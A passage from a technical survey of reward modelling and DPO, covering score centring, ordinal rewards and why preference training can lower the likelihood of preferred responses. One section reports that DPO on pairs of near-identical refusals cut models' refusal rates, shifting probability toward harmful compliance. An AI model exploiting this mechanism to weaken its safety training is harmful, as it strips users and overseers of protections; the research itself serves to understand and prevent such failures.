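*DARC* (2026) makes reward models comparable within a prompt by subtracting each model's average score for that prompt and dividing by its standard deviation. This also discards anything the scores might have indicated about whether the answers were good overall. It doesn't remove errors that vary from response to response, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that such an error can change which response wins even when all the judges share it.

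### Deciding whether any answer is acceptable

Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts can mean picking the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by changing the data: annotators may reject all the responses on offer. Fixing the score of rejection at zero gives

$$P(\text{choose } y_i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, for rejection. The score $R(x,y_i)$ is then the log-odds of choosing that response over rejecting everything, and the free constant is gone. A positive score means that the response is good enough for this prompt. The standard may still differ between prompts, since people tolerate more in a poem than in a medical answer, so equal scores needn't mean equal quality.

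Rho and Lee tested the idea with a 270-million-parameter language model that continued film reviews, using a sentiment classifier with added noise in place of human annotators. Even when the reward model had a meaningful zero, the number of unacceptable responses it accepted rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with the best of 32, because the highest of 32 noisy scores often belongs to an overrated response. Generating drafts in two batches of 16, with an acceptance threshold that rose with the number of drafts, cut the count to 63 and lowered the average true reward only from 0.486 to 0.466. An absolute standard is useful here, but it doesn't protect against ordinary errors in the reward model.

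### Centring the scores

The most common way to set the constant requires no new data. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty, $\eta\,(r_c+r_r)^2$, that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Its derivative with respect to each score is $2\eta(r_c+r_r)$, so it moves both scores in the same direction, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss moves them in opposite directions. *ToolRM* (2025) uses this penalty for reward models that score software tool calls, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it for mathematical reasoning.

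Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, measured what centring does. They train reward models for individual users and want to learn from single responses that nobody has labelled. To do so, they fit a threshold for each user and label responses as liked or disliked according to their scores. They prove that

$$L_{\mathrm{cross}}\le L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the ordinary pairwise loss, $m$ is the average score of a pair, and $L_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is the loss when a chosen response is compared with the rejected response from a different pair. If the pair averages vary little between prompts, a model that ranks well within pairs also ranks well across them.

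In four settings on two datasets, centring alone changed accuracy within prompts by at most 0.1 percentage points for the users in the training data, as the theory predicts. But training on the single responses reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and increased it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring.

Perfectly centred scores can still put a bad answer above a good one, as the second row of the earlier table shows. Xu and colleagues' cross-prompt measure would count this as correct, because it treats every chosen response as better than every rejected response from another pair. Centring in effect treats the average pair as equally good for every prompt. That may be reasonable for guessing which answers a user would choose, but it's wrong if some prompts get much better answers than others.

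Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that this can matter. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six open reward models to select the top 30% of responses across all prompts. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, the ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. This subtraction adjusts the scores of a finished model, whereas the centring penalty acts during training.

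So the constants carried information about quality, even though three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences, using a loss that doesn't constrain the constants. A network that learns to give lower scores to factual errors when comparing responses to the same prompt plausibly does the same across prompts. Still, much of the variation in the constants seems arbitrary. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores was between prompts, while human ratings of the same responses showed essentially no variation between prompts.

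### Ordinal scores and quality labels

A bounded scale might seem to solve the problem, since scores can't drift beyond its ends. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities that a language model gives to those digits. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution, $p_c$, exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's distribution, $p_r$:

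$$P(s_c>s_r)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j<i}p_r(j)$$

The paper proves that maximising this chance pushes the chosen response's distribution towards 9 and the rejected response's towards 1. Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ in the chosen response's distribution from rating $k$ to $k+1$ increases the objective by $\varepsilon\,p_r(k)$, because the chosen response now also beats a rejected response rated $k$. Moving $\varepsilon$ in the rejected response's distribution from $k+1$ down to $k$ increases it by $\varepsilon\,p_c(k+1)$. Neither change can ever reduce the objective, so the pressure remains even if both answers are excellent.

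However, if the chosen response is certain to get a 3 and the rejected one a 2, moving them further apart gains nothing, because the predicted chance of the chosen response winning is already 100%. Softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, so some pressure to separate them remains, but it becomes very weak once the distributions barely overlap. The bounded scale therefore limits but does not remove the freedom to shift both scores together.

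The paper labels each response good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to absolute quality. Good responses should be rated 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. If both responses in a pair are good, the objective counts only the combinations in which both ratings lie between 7 and 9 and the chosen response is rated higher. The rejected response then gets a 7 or an 8 instead of being pushed towards 1. When the labels differ, every combination of ratings within the two ranges would count equally, so the method adds combinations to keep some pressure towards the ends of each range.

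With a model of 32 billion parameters, the labels reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Ranking accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The paper suggests that its labels for general data, which came from an AI with simple manual correction, were too noisy. In a role-play task, more careful human labels raised a smaller model's overall score from 64.3% to 65.4%, compared with 63.5% for a Bradley-Terry model.

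### Fitting ratings or fitting differences

Collecting absolute ratings and training the reward model to predict them avoids the free constant. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that such a model also gets comparisons right if its predictions are accurate. For example, if every score is within 0.1 of the truth, every difference is within 0.2. But accurate differences don't guarantee accurate scores, as the earlier table shows.

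Ratings have problems too. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that a rater who doesn't know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two responses is better. Language models acting as judges have similar trouble. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), ratings on a scale of 0 to 10 clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discouraged it. *MENLO* (2025), which had models judge how native-like responses in 47 languages sounded, found that showing two responses side by side improved preference accuracy by up to 18.0% over scoring them separately. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving scenes, a model that saw two images together predicted preferences with 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for one that scored each image alone.

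These gains come from judging both options together. But *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that comparing every pair among $G$ outputs takes $G(G-1)/2$ evaluations, and that some judges change their verdict when the order is reversed. The paper's reward model therefore learns partly from pairs but scores each output separately when it guides further training.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two losses for use when ratings are already available. One fits the ratings themselves, and the other fits only the differences between ratings for the same prompt. They assume the true reward is a part the model can learn plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. Fitting differences removes that term, which would otherwise distort the fit. But it discards information, which hurts if the term is small and the data contain few informative comparisons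 within a prompt.

In the experiment with language model responses, fitting differences did better when each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512, it reduced regret (the average shortfall from the best available choice) by 9.7% to 24.0%, depending on the source of the ratings. Preference datasets usually have far fewer responses per prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reached nearly the opposite conclusion for selection across prompts. They trained models on the same ratings with and without a term for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, including the correct averages improved the selected responses by 0.118 points, although the model trained without them ranked responses within prompts slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%). The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured choices within a prompt, where the prompt's average is only a distraction.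 It isn't clear how much the improved selection helps in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fine-tuned models on data filtered with raw and with centred scores, and found no difference in a preliminary comparison.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts can also fix the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. If raters compare an answer to prompt A with an answer to prompt B, the two prompts' constants can no longer shift independently, and enough such comparisons would leave a single constant for the whole dataset. The paper argues that these labels could be more reliable than same-prompt labels, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. That depends on whether people can judge answers to unrelated questions on a common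 scale, and a similar difficulty made absolute ratings unattractive.

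## Why training on preference pairs can lower the preferred response

If training could change each word's logit separately, teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never" would always make "No" more likely. When two words compete for the same position, softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the margin is simply the difference between their logits, $z_c-z_r$. A DPO step therefore raises $z_c$ by some amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers $z_r$ equally, without changing the other logits. The small-step approximation used earlier for the squeezing effect then gives

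$$\Delta\log p_c\approx\varepsilon\,(1-p_c+p_r),\qquad \Delta\log p_r\approx-\varepsilon\,(1+p_c-p_r)$$

The first expression is never negative. Suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. A step with $\varepsilon=1$ takes them to 0.964, 0.015 and 0.021.

Yet "No" became far less likely when Razin and colleagues ran this experiment on a real model. This can happen because a network computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update aimed at one word also moves others. The last layer of a language model gives each token $i$ a vector $W_i$ and computes its logit as the dot product $W_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state that represents the text so far. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one prompt with one-word answers, the chosen token can never lose probability if $h$ stays fixed and training changes only the token vectors. So the fall in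 their experiment must come from changes in the hidden state.

Earlier work blamed the fall in the preferred response's probability on large datasets, limited model capacity, near-identical responses or the SFT stage. These may make it worse, but none of them is necessary. Razin and colleagues saw the fall in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, and also in models that had skipped SFT.

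### Gradient entanglement

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the list of its derivatives with respect to all the network's weights, and let $g_r$ be the same for the rejected response. A gradient step on the DPO loss changes the weights by $s\,(g_c-g_r)$, where $s=\eta\beta(1-a)$ combines the step size with the factor that DPO applies to the whole pair. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this change in the weights:

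$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx s\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx s\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives these equations and calls the coupling *gradient entanglement*. The dot product $g_c\cdot g_r$ is positive if changes to the weights that make one response more likely tend to make the other more likely too. Chen and colleagues, who derive the same equations for continuous training, report that it is usually positive in fine-tuning. When it is positive, pushing down the probability of the rejected response also pushes down the probability of the chosen one.

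Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the margin changes by $s\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$, which is never negative. The loss can therefore improve in three ways.

| Size of $g_c\cdot g_r$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | rises | falls |
| Above $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | falls | falls faster |
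| Above $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | rises faster | rises |

The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed both vectors' squared lengths at once, so a small step never lowers the probability of the chosen response while raising that of the rejected one.

People often summarise this by saying that the chosen response falls when the two responses are too similar, but similarity is not enough. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients turns the condition for a fall into

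$$\cos(g_c,g_r)>\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert}$$

If the two gradients are equally long, the right-hand side is 1 and the chosen response's log-probability cannot fall, however similar the responses are. If the rejected gradient is twice as long, it falls whenever the cosine is above 0.5. For example, with lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the dot product is 1.2. The chosen log-probability then changes by $-0.2s$ and the rejected one by $-2.8s$, so the margin still grows by $2.6s$.

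Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. This is plausible, since unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients than likely ones, and a long response sums the gradients of more tokens. The result is the case in the second row of the table, which *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. In a DPO run on 100 pairs, the average log-probability of chosen responses fell by 61 between the first epoch and the thousandth, while that of rejected responses fell by 178.

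The equations also cover losses that weight the two responses differently. If a loss pushes the chosen response up with weight $d_c$ and the rejected one down with weight $d_r$, the chosen response falls when $d_r\,(g_c\cdot g_r)>d_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. Yuan and colleagues compared several losses on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall under DPO, which weights them equally, but that of the chosen response rose under losses that also reward its likelihood. These results agree with the equations but are a weak test of them, because almost any theory would predict that directly rewarding a response's likelihood makes it more likely.

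### Which texts tie the gradients together

The equations hold for any network trained by gradient descent, so they don't explain why the dot product should be large for ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues look for the reason in the words the two responses share. The responses "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement" differ at the first word, where both follow the same prompt, so the probability of the chosen token rises there, as in the calculation with separate logits. If the two responses began with the same words, those words would have no effect, because the same token after the same text contributes equally to both gradients and cancels.

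The preferred response can become less likely because of the words that come after the point where the two responses differ. Training pushes "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative", but the two contexts are so similar that each push more or less applies in both. The pushes don't cancel, because the push on a token is stronger when the token is less likely. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The upward push on its logit is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the net effect is downward.

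If all the remaining probability belongs to one other word and any logit change in one context applies fully in the other, a step of size one lowers the shared word's log-probability in the chosen response by about 0.02. Every shared word after the difference can add to this drop, and fifty drops of this size would cancel a gain of 1 at the word that differs. The argument depends on the shared words being at least as likely after the chosen beginning as after the rejected one. If the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 were swapped, the shared word would become more likely in the chosen response.

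Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a set of tweets, each paired with a correct and an incorrect statement of its sentiment. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely during DPO, and the cosine between the two responses' gradients soon turned negative. The chosen response became less likely when both responses ended in the same word or phrase. The long ending ("sentiment based on my judgement") produced a larger fall and a higher cosine than the short one ("sentiment"). Compared token by token, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words had a cosine close to 1.

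In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall, but the probabilities of the chosen responses fell anyway. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. The mismatch may also arise because the equations describe a step on a single pair. Training used many pairs, so a response such as "Positive sentiment" was the chosen answer to some tweets and the rejected answer to others. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared words increase the coupling, but not that the condition predicts whether the chosen response's probability will rise or fall.

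The two responses in an ordinary preference pair rarely differ by only one word, but they still share a lot of vocabulary. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, counted the tokens in Anthropic-HH. They found that 69 token types, mostly function words, punctuation and the like, made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses. At several points in a DPO run, they recomputed the gradients without the terms for frequent tokens, and the average cosine between the gradients was lower every time. They didn't show that this alone stops the probability of chosen responses from falling, which would also depend on the lengths of the gradients.

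Frequent tokens also seem to carry little information about which response is better. When Saini and colleagues gave a reward model only the frequent tokens of each response, its choices matched the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 67.8% on the full responses, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, and 56.7% with the same number of random tokens removed. If this holds generally, much of the coupling comes from words that have little to do with the preference.

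### Where the hidden state moves

Shared endings can't explain the experiment with "No" and "Never", because one-word answers have no endings. The explanation that Razin and colleagues give uses the geometry of the last layer. The margin between two tokens is $(W_c-W_r)\cdot h$, so a gradient step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_c-W_r$. The logit of any token $i$ then changes in proportion to

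$$W_i\cdot(W_c-W_r)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens have in common. If the two tokens are close in meaning, it may cancel most of the chosen token's meaning, and the remainder can point towards something quite different.

A toy model with two-dimensional vectors and three words shows how this can happen. The vector for "No" is (−1, 1), for "Never" (−1.5, 1) and for "Yes" (1.5, 1). The first coordinate roughly measures agreement, so it is lower for "Never", which is a stronger denial than "No". Training changes only the hidden state. Each word also has a fixed bias added to its logit, and the biases set the starting probabilities at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes".

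Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state towards agreement, along (−1, 1) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, 0). A step of size 4 moves it by (2, 0), which lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 3.

| Step size | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.071 | 0.158 | 10.9 |
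| 2 | 0.559 | 0.040 | 0.401 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0.893 | 23.1 |

The preference for "No" over "Never" grows at every step, as the loss requires, while "Yes" goes from the least likely word to the most likely.

The toy example also fits the entanglement equations. A token's gradient with respect to the hidden state is its vector minus the probability-weighted average of all the vectors. That average starts at (−0.925, 1), which gives $g_c=(-0.075,0)$ and $g_r=(-0.575,0)$. The two gradients point the same way, but the rejected one is nearly eight times as long, so the condition for the preferred response's probability to fall is met. The fall is slow at first because "No" dominates the average, and it speeds up as "Yes" gains probability.

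The direction in which "Never" differs from "No" matters as much as the distance between them. If the vector for "Never" were (−0.5, 1), making it a weaker denial, it would be just as close to "No". But the hidden state would move along (−0.5, 0), which would raise the probability of "No" and lower that of "Yes".

In a real network the token vectors train as well, and both effects appear in the formula that Razin and colleagues derive for single-token responses. The chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

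$$(1-p_c+p_r)\,\lVert h\rVert^2+\big(W_c-\bar W\big)\cdot\big(W_c-W_r\big),\qquad \bar W=\sum_j p_jW_j$$

The first term comes from training the token vectors and is never negative. It contains the same factor as the calculation with separate logits. The second comes from training the hidden state and can have either sign. The chosen token loses probability only if the second term is negative and outweighs the first. (The derivation treats the hidden state as something that training can adjust freely, although in reality it depends on the weights of the earlier layers.)

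The words that gained probability in the experiments mostly fit this account. When the two answers had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" preferred to "No", the chosen answer still lost probability, but the notable gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When the answers were similar, the gains often went to words with the opposite meaning. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of other spellings of "Sure", but also of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues also found that the difference between the two token vectors often has a large component at right angles to the chosen token's vector, which means much of the update has little to do with the chosen word. However, the three-word toy model cannot reproduce the later shift from "Yes" to another spelling of "no" in the OLMo-1B runs.

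### The CHES score

For longer responses there is a hidden state at every position, and the token vectors are the same at all of them. Pushing down the rejected response's tokens therefore also affects the chosen response wherever the hidden states are similar. Razin and colleagues show that the size of this effect depends on the dot products between the hidden states of the two responses, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. The coefficients lie between −2 and 2 and were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined. Setting them all to 1 gives the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

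$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. Computing the score requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

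To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES and took five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set with DPO. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. That probability fell sharply in the sets with high scores and rose in the sets with low ones. Two other measures of similarity did not predict the falls: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden states.

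Pairs in ordinary datasets usually differ throughout, so small differences in edit distance may mean little there. This could explain why edit distance failed as a predictor, even though the chosen responses in the sentiment experiment became less likely when the pairs shared endings and were nearly identical.

Length complicates the interpretation of CHES. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In the extreme case where every hidden state was the same unit vector, the score would depend only on the number of tokens in each response. A chosen response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 15 would have a score of 150 − 100 = 50, while swapping the two lengths would give 150 − 225 = −75.

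Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, so they filter data using averages of the hidden states instead of sums. But their ranking experiment used sums, and it did not include the plain difference in length as a comparison. Some of the score's success may reflect longer rejected responses, which would also tend to have larger gradients.

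### What other pairs contribute

The analysis so far covers one preference pair, but in practice each update usually combines many. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases using 64 prompts with responses from GPT-4o. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and a lightly reworded version of it became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the probability of an unrelated response to the same prompt hardly changed. After one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to updates on one pair affecting other pairs with related meanings.

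Razin and colleagues work out part of this spillover for one-word answers. Suppose the model is learning to answer "No" to one prompt and to prefer "Yes" to "Maybe" on another. If the hidden states for the two prompts have a positive dot product, training on the second prompt also raises "Yes" and lowers "Maybe" on the first. If "Yes" is already more likely than "Maybe" there, the net effect is to lower the probability of "No". Training on one pair then partly undoes training on the other, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other. The effect would be stronger if "No" were the rejected answer in the second pair. Among the prompts that Razin and colleagues checked, the hidden states of any two had a positive dot product.

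Kim and colleagues also give a theorem stating that a DPO gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than it should according to the current implicit rewards, and lowers it if the response wins less often than that.

Suppose a response wins two of its three comparisons, so its observed winning probability is 67%. If the model implies 80%, training makes the response less likely, even though it usually wins. This corrects an overestimate, so it isn't a side effect of the method. But it can only happen to a response that appears in several comparisons. In a typical dataset, each chosen response appears once and wins, so its observed winning probability is 100%. The model-implied probability starts at 50% and is always below 100%, so by this rule training should never make the chosen response less likely.

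The rule fails here because the proof uses only each response's own derivative and leaves out how updates for one response affect another. This is equivalent to setting $g_c\cdot g_r$ to zero in the entanglement equations. The rule is therefore better understood as describing what DPO would do if each response had its own parameter. Kim and colleagues themselves explain real models' departures from the rule by correlations between responses.

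### Which response is easier to move

Entanglement explains how the chosen response can fall, but a common explanation starts from the claim that the rejected response is easier to move. The DPO loss depends on $\log p_c-\log p_r$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ now stand for the probabilities of whole responses. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$, so

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial p_r}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial p_c}=-\frac{p_c}{p_r}$$

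When the chosen response has a probability of 0.85 and the rejected one 0.10, the DPO loss is 8.5 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected probability as to an equal change in the chosen one. This ratio grows as training widens the gap between the two probabilities. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to steer the chosen response and ends up mainly suppressing the rejected one. They argue that the chosen response's probability then tends to fall too, because the two responses often share tokens and patterns.

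One example is a small three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. At first, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose and those of the rejected responses fell. Later, the chosen responses also became less likely, while responses that never appeared in the preference data became more likely. Over the same period, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability became very large, and the derivative with respect to the chosen probability shrank.

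This argument has the same weakness as Cho and colleagues' claim about unbounded updates, because the optimiser adjusts weights and changes probabilities only indirectly. In the weight update $s\,(g_c-g_r)$, the factor $s$ multiplies both gradients, so both terms shrink together as the rejected response becomes very unlikely.

A milder asymmetry remains when the model already favours the chosen response. If each token has its own logit, and the chosen and rejected tokens start with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10, seven eighths of the early gain in the log-probability margin comes from lowering the rejected token's probability, but the chosen token's probability still rises.

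By the same reasoning, the late decline in the small network must come from the weights that the prompts and responses share. Each prompt had one best response, which won every comparison, so with separate logits every update would have raised it, whatever the ratio of the derivatives. Yan and colleagues also varied the starting probabilities between 0.12 and 0.02, and the problem was relatively mild when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12. This fits both their argument and the squeezing effect, which is stronger when training pushes down an unlikely response.

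### Matching the explanations to the cases

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they describe different reasons for the same dot product to be large. For a small step on one pair, the entanglement equations apply whatever the reason. But they cover only the two responses in the pair, so they don't determine which other responses gain probability. The squeezing effect concerns where the lost probability goes, so it requires a separate explanation, although Chen and colleagues write that the coupling explains it.

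For one prompt with one-word answers, the movement of the hidden state explains both why the preferred response becomes less likely and which words gain probability. Squeezing and the ratio of derivatives can't explain why the preferred response becomes less likely in this case. For long responses that differ in only a few words, the shared words after the difference are the most direct explanation. When the responses differ throughout, CHES is the best-supported predictor of which pairs are worst affected, and squeezing may help to explain why the model's most likely tokens gain probability. Spillover from other prompts is needed to explain cases where a pair behaves as intended when trained alone but not when trained in a batch.

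Real training runs combine long responses, thousands of prompts and many steps, so several of these mechanisms probably operate at once, and it is unclear how much of the fall each one causes. Under all of them, whether the probability of a chosen response rises or falls depends on the data and the model as well as the loss, so the same DPO loss can raise it in one set of pairs and lower it in another.

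## How far preferred responses fall, and whether it does harm

When a preferred response loses probability, the harm depends on which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement *benign* if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. For example, switching from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but switching from "No" to "Yes" reverses the model's answer.

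### One prompt and one-word answers

The experiment with "No" and "Never" was one of several that Razin and colleagues ran on models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters. They began with one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. They did this ten times for each pair of words, with different prompts. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs.

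| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred word | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | spellings of "yes" | none noted |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a spelling of "no" | spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | spellings of "yes" | none noted |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
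| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | spellings of "yes" | none noted |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Preferred responses fell by 0.21 to 0.96, but the larger falls weren't more harmful. The largest was benign, since Llama-3-8B mostly moved from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word. In the smallest, a model being trained to answer "No" became more likely to answer "yes" or "Yeah".

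The results were similar with IPO, a loss that penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. The target stops the margin from growing forever, but the margin is still a difference, so the probabilities of both responses can fall as it approaches the target.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for the same effect in safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and used a judge model to label each one as a refusal or not. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one (choosing at random gave similar results).

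Because the models refused so often, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts.

The likely reason is the same as for "No" and "Never". Two refusals of the same request have similar hidden states, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the main alternative to refusing a request is complying with it.

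When refusals drop after preference training, the cause is often a trade-off with helpfulness. Razin and colleagues say that can't be the cause here, because they trained the models only to refuse. Refusal was the aim, but some pairs contained two harmful answers, so the chosen response in those pairs was itself harmful. They also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two harmful answers. In both cases, the chosen responses became less likely and the refusal rate fell.

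For the harmful pairs, the chosen harmful answers lost probability, yet the model gave harmful answers more often, so other harmful answers must have gained probability. The probability of one exact response can therefore fall while the total probability of similar responses rises.

DPO can teach refusal with better data. When the pairs came from a varied set of models and humans had labelled them, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate held up. But pairs of near-equivalent responses will turn up whenever developers keep training a fairly well-behaved model on its own outputs.

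### Mathematics and summaries

Researchers had noticed the fall before it had a name. Pal and colleagues described it in *Smaug* (2024) and suspected that pairs differing in only a few words caused it. Pang, Yuan and colleagues observed it in mathematics in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school word problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. The table shows accuracy on new problems from the same dataset, GSM8K.

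| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 73.1% |

The log-probability of the correct solutions fell during DPO, and it fell more when SFT came first. DPO still helped the original model, so a fall doesn't rule out improvement. But DPO after SFT ended about five points below SFT alone, which looks like damage. With the added SFT term, the correct solutions became more likely and accuracy was much higher. That term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping the fall. However, SFT alone also trains directly on correct solutions, and it reached only 65.2%.

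Lowering the probability of preferred responses may be especially harmful in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. When a correct solution loses probability, few other correct answers could gain it.

More recent measurements track individual responses. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on the TL;DR summarization dataset and recorded the log-probability of every chosen summary after each epoch. Of the summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. In this setting, later training almost never reversed an early fall.

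GPT-4 also compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Chosen summaries were already losing probability in the first epoch, when the win rate was slightly above half, so a moderate fall did no visible harm. The later decline in win rate may come from the continuing fall in probability, but four passes over the same data can also cause ordinary overfitting.

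### Vision-language models

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied InternVL3, a family of models that answer questions about images. They trained the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions on about 320,000 of their own unreleased preference pairs. They worry that training may lower the probability of the many correct words that the chosen and rejected descriptions of an image share. If it does, the model may stop relying on the image and instead write what usually appears in similar text.

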